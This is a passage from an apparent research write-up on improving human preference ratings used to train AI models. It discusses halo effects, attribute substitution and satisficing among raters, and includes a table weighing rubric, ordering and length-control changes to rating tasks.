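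The lawyers' rubrics show less of a halo effect than one might expect. The excellent outputs scored higher than the intermediate outputs on 14.1% of criteria, lower on 10.5%, and the same on the rest. If length or a general impression had influenced every criterion, the excellent outputs would have scored higher on most of them. The halo effect may have been weak because many criteria were specific enough to check.

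Splitting a question should remove substitution only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. "Does the response contain a factual error?" is nearly as hard as "Which response is more accurate?", because the rater has to know or look up the same facts. "Does the response say that the user owes no income tax on the gift?" is easy because the rater only has to read the response, and B's confident tone doesn't matter.

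An expert had to know the tax rule to write that question, so the rubric's author makes the difficult judgment instead of the rater. This works well for requests with a settled answer, but writing rubrics for thousands of prompts is expensive, and a rubric misses errors that its author didn't foresee. For example, a rubric that covers only the income tax would miss a false claim about the form that the giver files.

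Splitting the question into criteria also adds work. The lawyers spent more than twice as long on a rubric score as on a comparison, and a tired or poorly paid rater may start giving every criterion the same mark. Long lists of hard questions could therefore lead to both attribute substitution and satisficing, while a few checkable questions should reduce both.

### Which changes are worth making?

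| Change | Shortcut or error it addresses | Tested on preference raters? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate yes/no questions instead of a list to tick | Stopping after the first few options | No, but tested on tweet labels | Use for lists of faults. People mark more, but not necessarily more accurately |
| Scales worded for the item | Agreeing by default | No | Use, though most comparison tasks already do |
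| Random order of the two responses | Favoring one side | Yes | Always use. It has no effect on length |
| Random order of pairs | The same sequence affecting every rater | No | Use unless an algorithm must choose the next pair |
| Cognitive interviews and simpler wording | Misreading the question | No | Cheap and sensible, but unlikely to stop substitution |
| Single ratings instead of comparisons | Possibly judging by which response is longer | Yes, for agreement only | No gain in agreement, and the effect on length is unknown |
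| Rubrics instead of comparisons | Judging by length or overall impression | Yes, with lawyers | Promising where an expert can write checkable criteria, but slow |
| Pairs with the length difference reversed | None directly, but they reveal reliance on length | Yes, with lawyers | Use on a sample to measure the effect of length |

Researchers seem never to have tested yes/no items, item-specific scales, random pair order or cognitive interviews on preference raters. Yes/no items and item-specific scales would be easy to try, because a developer can randomly assign raters to different screens for the same pairs. As with attention checks, the pairs need known answers, and the shorter response should be the accurate one in about half of them.
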